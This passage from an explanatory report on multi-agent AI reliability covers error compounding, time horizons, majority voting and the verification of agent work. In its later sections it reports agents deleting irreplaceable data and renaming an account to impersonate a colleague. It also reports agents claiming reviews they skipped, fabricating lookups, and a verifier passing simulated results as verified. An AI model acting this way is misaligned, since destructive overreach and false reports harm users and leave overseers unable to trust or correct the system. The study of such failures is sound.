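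The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure how much extra computation comes from coordination failures between agents, which the researchers estimate from the tokens in execution traces. This definition doesn't fit independent agents well, since they never communicate and the researchers counted no coordination failures among them when they classified errors. The extra computation may come from mistakes that several agents repeat and none corrects.

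A separate calculation shows how failures can grow when a goal depends on several subtasks. Suppose there are n independent subtasks, each fails with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result. Each subtask succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np.

The bound np adds up the separate chances of failure. It can overestimate the chance of at least one failure, because it counts a run with two failures twice, but it can't underestimate it. With p = 5% and three subtasks, the chance is 14.3% and the bound is 15%. With ten subtasks, the chance is 40.1% and the bound is 50%.

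A group of three subtasks is thus at most three times as likely to fail as one of them. The trace-level factor of 17.2 is consistent with this bound because it measures extra work rather than the chance of failure. Agents can use any number of tokens repeating or repairing one mistake, whether or not the task eventually fails.

The formula assumes that nobody catches a failure, that combining the results adds no errors, and that failures are independent. Independence is doubtful when agents run the same model. In one of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a code branch. If all n subtasks failed together, the chance of at least one failure would be only p, which is still within the bound.

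Giving the same subtask to several agents is a weaker safeguard when the agents share mistakes. If three agents each fail 5% of the time, all three fail together once in 8,000 cases when their failures are independent, but once in 20 when they always make the same mistakes.

### How well the study predicts

Kim and colleagues' regression explains about 37% of the variation in success among combinations left out when fitting it (cross-validated R-squared of 0.373). A simpler version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so measures of coordination add little to the prediction.

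Error amplification had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its effect in combination with single-agent success was significant (p = 0.022), but not after a correction for testing many terms. The data could hardly isolate such an effect, because the researchers used one amplification value per structure for all six benchmarks.

The regression correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations left out, compared with 20% for random choice. But those combinations came from the same benchmarks and models as the rest of the data. When the researchers tested three newer models on web research, the regression predicted that the hybrid structure would be best for all three, and another structure did better each time.

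Even with better models, the best groups in that newer test still beat single agents on this kind of task, by 48% to 45% with GPT-5.2, 50% to 36% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 48% to 34% with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

The main results for the software and command-line benchmarks come from only 20 tasks per combination, so they are typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The prompts also weren't adapted to each model, so a carefully tuned group of agents might do better than those tested.

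### The dispute over using several agents

In June 2025, Cognition and Anthropic published opposing advice a day apart. Cognition's Yan argued that developers should by default rule out designs in which agents act without seeing one another's decisions, and that a single agent working through the task in order was safer. Anthropic reported that several agents worked much better than one for research. Its system, which used Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

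The group also used far more tokens. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't show that a group beats a single agent with the same token budget. When Kim and colleagues tried to match budgets on web research, the best structure averaged a 9.2% gain across their nine main models. With the three newer models, the best group's gain ranged from 6.7% to 41.2%. Their models and questions differed from Anthropic's, so the results aren't directly comparable.

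Yan's single-agent alternative can also lose details, just as a briefing can, because an agent on a long task eventually needs compaction. Yan suggests having a separate model do the compaction but acknowledges that this is hard to get right.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest, because they had different tasks in mind. Anthropic also advised against using several agents for tasks where they all need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and it counted most coding among these tasks. Yan noted approvingly that Claude Code's subagents at the time usually only answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent. Subagents that only search are safer because they don't make changes that can conflict.

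Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, revised the advice after ten months. Cognition now uses several agents, but in its preferred designs only one writes code, while the others review its work or give advice. Its reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without the coding agent's context, contrary to the earlier advice to share everything. Yan argues that this is because a fresh reviewer has less text to process and may question a bad instruction that the coding agent followed. Cognition sells these products, and the essay doesn't compare its groups of agents with a single agent given the same budget.

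Cognition also has an orchestrator that divides larger projects among several Devins. Yan reports that orchestrators gave overly detailed instructions despite having little context on the code, and wrote them as if their subagents had the same context they did, which was wrong. Subagents didn't pass on discoveries that other subagents needed unless the engineers did extra work to make them do so. Yan still considers large groups of agents without a clear structure "mostly a distraction".

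Anthropic's advice became more cautious too. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), a guide the company published in January 2026 tells most developers that they don't need several agents. For those who do, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work.

Anthropic's workshop *Compose multi-agent systems with Skills and MCP* covers when a subagent is worth using. Notes by jc-aiwiki describe an inventory agent with more than a dozen tools, three of which started subagents. A redesign kept only one subagent, replaced many of the custom tools with general ones, and moved business rules into "skills", files of instructions that the agent loads when needed. The agent's test score rose from 62% to 92%, and it used fewer tokens.

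The workshop changed several things at once, so its results don't show whether removing subagents caused the improvement. In *The Structure Is The Intelligence*, a blogger repeated the exercise with some differences and made the changes one at a time. The original agent ran all three subagents on every task, needed or not, and failed 29% of the time. Moving the rules from a 402-line prompt into skill files was enough to raise the score to 100% on the 12 test tasks. In this case, the unnecessary subagents added cost, but the overloaded prompt seems to have harmed quality more.

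Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these go out of date as models improve. Some subagents could therefore become unnecessary, but better models may also make groups of agents more useful. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will increasingly train agents to coordinate instead of relying on prompts.

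Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 give some support to both possibilities. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. Running Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But the separate agents had instructions to focus on the projects' core code, and about half of the group's findings were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. The methods had only 12 findings in common, so using both would have found more than either alone.

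In another experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Telling them to form particular teams, or to take orders from one agent acting as chief executive, made little difference. The 80-agent groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by keeping each agent to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 regularly worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the groups built bad games, including those that coordinated best.

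## How errors build up over many steps

Handoffs between agents can add errors, but errors also build up when one agent does all the work. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will usually fail a task of 100 steps if a single mistake ruins the result.

### The simplest model

Let p be the probability that an agent does one step correctly. (In the earlier calculation about groups of subtasks, p was the chance of failure.) Suppose that p is the same for every step, that the outcome of one step has no effect on the others, that nobody repairs a mistake, and that the task needs every step. The chance of getting all n steps right is then

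P(success) = p^n.

To find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, set p^n = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Step success | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 50% length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

When errors are rare, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that single-step tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks like a small gain on such a test, but it increases the 50% length from 69 steps to 138. A further rise to 99.75% doubles the length again.

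A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and must finish 90% of its tasks, those tasks can be only about 10 steps long.

### Repairs, hard steps and unnecessary steps

Suppose the harness checks every step and repairs 90% of errors. An agent with 99% step success then has a step error rate of 0.1% instead of 1%. Its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. In general, a check that repairs a share c of errors multiplies that length by about 1/(1 − c), so repairing half of them roughly doubles it.

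This assumes the check never spoils a correct result. If it also turned 0.1% of correct results into wrong ones, the step error rate would be about 0.2% and the 50% length would be 348 steps, which would remove about half the benefit.

Agents also sometimes repair their own mistakes. In the knowledge-graph tests by Wang and colleagues, agents recovered from 5% to 30% of their first errors, depending on how they chose their moves. With 30% recovery, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would have a 50% chance of completing 99 steps. That is up from 69 steps without recovery, but still far fewer than with a good check.

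The steps in a real task also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent does 99 easy steps with 99.9% success each and one hard step with 50% success. It finishes the task 45% of the time. If every step instead had the average success rate of 99.4%, it would finish 55% of the time. Making the easy steps perfect would raise the result only from 45% to 50%, so any effort should go into the hard step, perhaps by splitting it or giving it to a person.

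Some steps can fail without affecting the result, such as a search for a hotel that the traveller would have rejected anyway. If only 60 of the 100 steps have to be right, an agent with 99% step success finishes 55% of the time instead of 37%.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In the simplest model, an agent's hundredth step is also as reliable as its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption by giving each language model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the language model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the list of words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied all the necessary knowledge, any errors had to come from execution.

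The main tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs. If a model had a constant 99% success rate per turn, its share of runs without a mistake would take 69 turns to fall below half.

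The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. This could have been because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with the models' own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

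Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". They suggest it comes from training models to predict the most likely next piece of text, since a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models were no less prone to it.

Self-conditioning matters when a task allows some mistakes or lets the agent repair them, because an agent that has already made mistakes will make new ones faster than the simplest model predicts. It can't reduce the chance of a perfect run, which contains no mistakes to imitate. To limit the effect, a harness could remove failed attempts from the context or give the next subtask to a fresh subagent, but an agent that can't see what it already tried may try it again.

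Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were largely unaffected by self-conditioning and could carry out many more steps in a single turn. In these 2025 tests, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps in one turn without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the counts are useful mainly for showing how much reasoning helped.

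### Measuring length in human time

The steps in Sinha's task are easy to count, but most real tasks have no agreed number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

METR pays experts to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take experts two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

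A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time horizons mostly measure work that is hard to split between agents, because METR excludes work that divides trivially into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

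### The half-life hypothesis

A falling success curve raises the question of when agents fail. The hazard is the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is constant for each minute of human working time. This is the p^n model with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then succeeds on a task of length t with probability

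S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

The horizon acts like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The formula also gives horizons for higher success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data. If the hypothesis is right, it suggests that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

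People's success fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. The human experts in METR's data succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord's essay gives the constant-hazard prediction at 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%. This makes the gap larger than the essay suggests. The gap may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, or because the curve mixes people of different ability.

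Ord has since given up the hypothesis. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes a 2026 revision in which Ord concludes that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Ord reached this conclusion after analyses that fitted a Weibull curve, which generalises exponential decay by adding a shape parameter. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard, a lower value means a falling hazard, and a higher value means a rising one. Hamilton (2026) found a shape of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

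If the hazard falls over the course of a task, an agent that has got through the first half will probably finish, and replacing it would be a mistake. If the hazard rises, it may be better to stop the agent partway and give the rest to a fresh one.

### Why the curve can't settle it

Zhao shows that we can't tell from time-horizon curves whether the hazard rises or falls within a task, because the curves compare tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder per minute than others.

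Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of them. The other half are hard, and it has a 30% chance of getting through each hour. Within each task, the hazard, or chance of failing in the next hour, stays constant.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Prediction from a constant 60% per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
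| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 13% |

The agent fails almost all the long tasks that are hard, so its successes on long tasks come mostly from easy ones. The averages alone therefore make agents seem less likely to fail as they go, with a 60% chance of getting through the first hour and a 75% chance (45/60) of getting through the second. Ord had already warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote.

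Zhao proves that the hazard could even be rising. Under a standard model in which tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted shape of 0.8 is compatible with any true shape of 0.8 or more, including 1, which means a constant hazard, and 2, which means a steeply rising one. With more data of the same kind, researchers could measure the curve more precisely but couldn't narrow this range.

Repeated runs of the same tasks help, because they show how much the tasks differ. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, whereas about 60% would have been if the runs were independent. An anonymous 2026 paper that Zhao discusses used repeated runs to correct for differences in difficulty. Its corrected shape parameters were above 1, which would mean a rising hazard.

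But that result depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. A researcher who records only whether each task succeeded usually can't tell whether the assumption holds.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments, preregistering the main comparisons. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list, add the next entry in the other, and report the result. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem, so both had the same correct answers for the first 24 steps.

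In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model with reasoning switched on, tried 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, and in 573 (72%) when the task had 48 steps. Later experiments with fresh problems found gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 points less accurate on its first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

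With the decoding settings recommended for Qwen3-8B, the longer task's extra errors came near the end of the 24 steps it shared with the shorter task. The error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the shorter task and 13.4% in the longer one. Most of this gap came from the longer lists in the prompt. In an experiment that separated the causes, lengthening the lists raised the error rate by 11.5 percentage points, even though the model still had to report only 24 values. Asking for all 48 values raised it by only about 1.3 points more. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the gap. The gap also appeared when no step depended on the previous result, so mistakes carried forward can't fully explain it.

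The hazard also rose within the long runs. If it had stayed constant or fallen, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the chance of getting all 48 right was on average 49.5 percentage points below that square.

These were small models doing artificial arithmetic, and nobody has run the same test on METR's software tasks. Still, the results are evidence against treating a long task as a short one with more steps. They also suggest that splitting a task can make individual steps more reliable. If irrelevant entries in a list make a step harder, an agent given only what it needs for a subtask should do that subtask better.

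### Current time horizons

METR published its latest estimates in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, meaning the length of task it could finish, was 59 minutes.

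A system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, has much shorter horizons at higher success rates. How much shorter depends on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about 13 hours and the 99% horizon 35 minutes. METR fits a log-logistic curve, which falls more gradually at long task lengths. With a slope of 0.8, the value Zhao uses as an illustration, the 80% horizon would be 7 hours and the 99% horizon 8 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

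The 50% figure is uncertain too. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. METR's older set contained few very long tasks, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

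Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, every doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

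METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, since they are mainly self-contained software problems that a program can usually score. The November update added some tasks that require judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its research and that none of the results was good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

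Horizons for everyday work appear much shorter in data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own figures with extrapolations from METR's chart. According to Faisal, Naam puts the horizon at 80% success at about 9 minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The extrapolations were 41 and 33 times higher. The companies and METR used different tasks and methods, so the exact ratios may not mean much. But such a large gap is hard to explain by measurement error alone, and it is a good reason not to expect an agent to complete a week of ordinary office work unsupervised.

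### Very small steps and voting

All these results make long tasks look fragile. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that splitting a task more finely can make it more reliable, even though this adds steps, if several agents vote on every step.

They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In the 2025 tests that prompted the work, leading models did well with five or six disks but failed completely as the number grew. To have an even chance of finishing 20 disks without having to correct a mistake, an agent could average no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves.

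Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a new agent. The agent receives the current position and returns a move and the resulting position, which becomes the input for the next step. It doesn't receive the long history that made Sinha's and Zhao's models less accurate. Several agents answer each step independently, and the system accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes. It also discards answers with signs of error, such as the wrong format, because these may indicate bad reasoning too.

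The formula for the vote is easy to derive in the worst case, where all wrong votes go to the same answer. Let each vote be right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. Suppose the right answer wins after w wrong votes. It must then have w + k right votes, and any particular sequence of these votes has probability p^(w+k) × q^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × q^(w+k). Dividing one by the other gives (p/q)^k, whatever w is. Every way of winning is therefore (p/q)^k times as likely as its mirror image, so these are the overall odds in favour of the right answer:

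P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + q^k).

This takes few votes. Each vote increases the right answer's lead by p − q on average, so with p = 99%, a lead of four takes about 4.1 votes (4/0.98). The table applies the formula to all 1,048,575 moves with the same p.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
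| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

With four times as many model calls, a run that would certainly fail almost certainly succeeds. Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote would allow about 99 times as many steps at the same overall success rate, so the number of model calls per step grows very slowly as the task gets longer. Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error using a required lead of three votes (k = 3), and found that a relatively small model without reasoning was enough. By the formula, this lead gives at least a 90% chance of a perfect run when fewer than about 0.46% of individual votes are wrong.

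The steps have to be small for this to work. If each agent made 100 moves before a vote, with 99% success per move, only 37% of the answers would be entirely right. If the other 63% all agreed on the same wrong answer, voting with k = 4 would reduce the chance of choosing the right one to 10%. In practice, wrong answers usually differ, so the right one might still win, but it would need more votes. Voting on single moves avoids this problem because the right move is by far the most common answer.

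Voting across repeated samples works only if the correct answer is the most common one at every step. If the model's most common answer is wrong in just one position out of a million, taking more samples makes that mistake more certain. Independent samples from one model also can't correct a misunderstanding that all of them share. Sinha and colleagues found that combining parallel answers helped less than using a larger model on their running-total task. This may be partly because their models were working with a growing history.

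MAKER also needs someone to define the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find those steps itself. The current state must be short enough to pass on in full, and the system needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. MAKER required exact matches, although another model could judge whether differently worded answers agree. Agents also have to vote on a proposed action before any of them carries it out, since otherwise each agent might, for example, send its own version of the same email.

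A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose the puzzle because it allows no errors and can be made as long as one likes. But the objection applies beyond this puzzle, because ordinary code can often do tasks with exactly defined steps and a compact state. Voting is most useful when the steps are well defined but each needs some understanding of language, such as extracting the same fields from 100,000 invoices or sorting a large archive of letters by topic.

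In the Oslo trip, agents could vote on whether a fare includes a suitcase, because the fare rules contain the answer. Voting wouldn't help if the plan had no step for checking luggage, or if nobody had asked when the hotel's reception closes.

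## How results are checked and where failed runs go wrong

The earlier calculation of how errors build up assumed a check that repairs 90% of them. Real checks catch far fewer, often because they don't cover the evidence that would reveal the error.

A verifier is a test, program, model or person that checks a result before the system uses it. A harness can run one after every step, after each subtask or only at the end.

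### What each kind of check can see

Suppose an agent reports that it has booked the €205 flight to Torp, with a suitcase included, for the traveller from Lisbon. Four kinds of check could cover different parts of that report.

| Check | What it could examine | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Whether the price and arrival time are within the limits | A requirement nobody wrote a test for |
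| Comparison with the environment | Whether the airline's site lists the booking | Anything the system can't read, or that updates late |
| Second model | Whether the fare rules really include a suitcase | Mistakes it shares with the first model |
| Person | Whether Torp suits the traveller's other plans | Details buried in a long record |

Tests work well for the requirements they cover, but they often check only the end result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. An audit of the study's runs found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible.

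Checking a result against the environment means reading the actual booking, file or database instead of relying on the agent's account of it. Benchmarks often do this using access that a deployed system wouldn't have. The result of the check can also go out of date, for example if an agent edits a file again after the tests have passed.

A second model can judge things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether a report answers the question. But it also has biases, such as judging answers differently depending on their order.

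A person can notice that the request itself was a mistake, but people have limited attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a fault. The amount of review a system needs is also hard to predict from its accuracy. In another study the paper cites, two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

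### Why the worker's own summary is weak evidence

The number of errors that get past a verifier depends on how it treats wrong results in particular:

P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong) × P(accepted, given that it is wrong).

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its subtasks wrong. A verifier that accepts a fifth of the wrong results lets through errors in 2% of all subtasks. One that accepts nine tenths of them lets through 9%, which is barely better than having no verifier. The verifier's overall accuracy can hide this problem, because a verifier that accepted everything would judge 90% of the results correctly.

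A verifier that reads only the worker's summary is likely to accept most of the wrong results. For example, if the worker misreads a ticket's fare rules and reports that the fare includes a suitcase, nothing in the summary will look wrong. The verifier has to read the fare rules itself to catch the mistake.

Agents' summaries can also misdescribe their work. In one experiment that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the skipped files. In another, researchers made tools return faulty results. Agents flagged 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

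Using a different model as the verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes, and even then both models may rely on the same bad source. Zanolini (2026), summarised in the same paper, tested models that approve payments and found that every reliable way to fool them used a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the models' votes blocked 7.4%.

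### Symptoms, responsible agents and causes

To improve a system's checks, developers need to know what went wrong in its failed runs. Researchers first approached this by labelling the symptoms. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three categories:

- **System design** (44.2% of the failures they labelled) includes ignoring the task's requirements and repeating steps.
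- **Misalignment between agents** (32.3%) includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input.
- **Task verification** (23.5%) includes stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

A language model assigned the labels for the full set of 1,642 runs. Human annotators agreed closely, but their agreement was measured on only 15 runs. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. MAST also came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some of its failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

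In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Their corpus, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated all of these systems except Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Experts read the logs of each run and marked what they judged to be the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

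Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling which agent caused each failure and at which step. Before discussing their labels, they were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. Language models did much worse, with a best accuracy of 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

One run from a simulated software company shows why a symptom doesn't reveal its cause. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

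Those 81 turns could fairly be labelled "step repetition", but a rule against repetition would only have ended the run sooner, without getting the answer or restoring the account's name. A check would have been useful much earlier, when the agent decided to change an account instead of searching the staff directory.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University tried to trace such causes systematically in 95 failed runs from six systems, 88 of them from Who&When and seven from MAST's data. Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

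The faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, but the failure usually became visible after a further 67% of the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first affected the agents' plan or their beliefs about the task. The most common kind of fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information (42%). Fabrication, such as reporting a lookup that never happened, accounted for 26%. In another 11%, an agent misread or ignored something it had observed.

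In ten runs by the automatically generated teams, the manager garbled the task description or replaced it with another before the work began, so the other agents never received the real question.

In 40 of the 88 runs, the recorded origin of the failure was the step that the Who&When experts had marked as the decisive error. The origin came after that step in 11 runs and before it in 37. In those 37 runs, the agents had usually written a wrong assumption into the plan or list of facts, and the decisive step acted on it.

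Many of the runs also contained evidence that could have stopped the error.

| What happened in the 95 failed runs | Runs |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 (72%) |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation | 29 (31%) |
| Agents responded, usually by retrying or replanning | 34 |
| The response removed part of the faulty state | 4 |
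| The response removed all of it | 0 |

In 60 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence (88%), an agent received the evidence but didn't act on it. Agents never mentioned it in 41 of those runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused it.

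The study looked only at failed runs, and only at faults whose consequences reached the final failure, so a fault that the agents had fully repaired could hardly appear. The zero at the bottom of the table is therefore less bad than it sounds, and it doesn't measure how often agents recover in general. In most of the 11 runs where the recorded origin came after the experts' decisive step, the agents had in fact repaired the error the experts marked, and then failed because of another one.

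The study also can't compare the 72% with a figure for successful runs, which may contain just as much evidence against mistaken beliefs. An annotator who knows that a run failed can more easily see which observation mattered.

The study does show that the same symptom can have different causes. Claude assigned MAST's "incorrect verification" label to 44 runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a corrupted handoff, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective brief. Checking sources might catch a fabrication, but it wouldn't reveal that the agents were answering the wrong question.

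Claude also judged which safeguards could have addressed each fault. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have helped in 74% of runs, a fixed record of the task's requirements in 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the environment in 43%. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it after a reset. The percentages are estimates, because nobody reran the agents with these safeguards in place.

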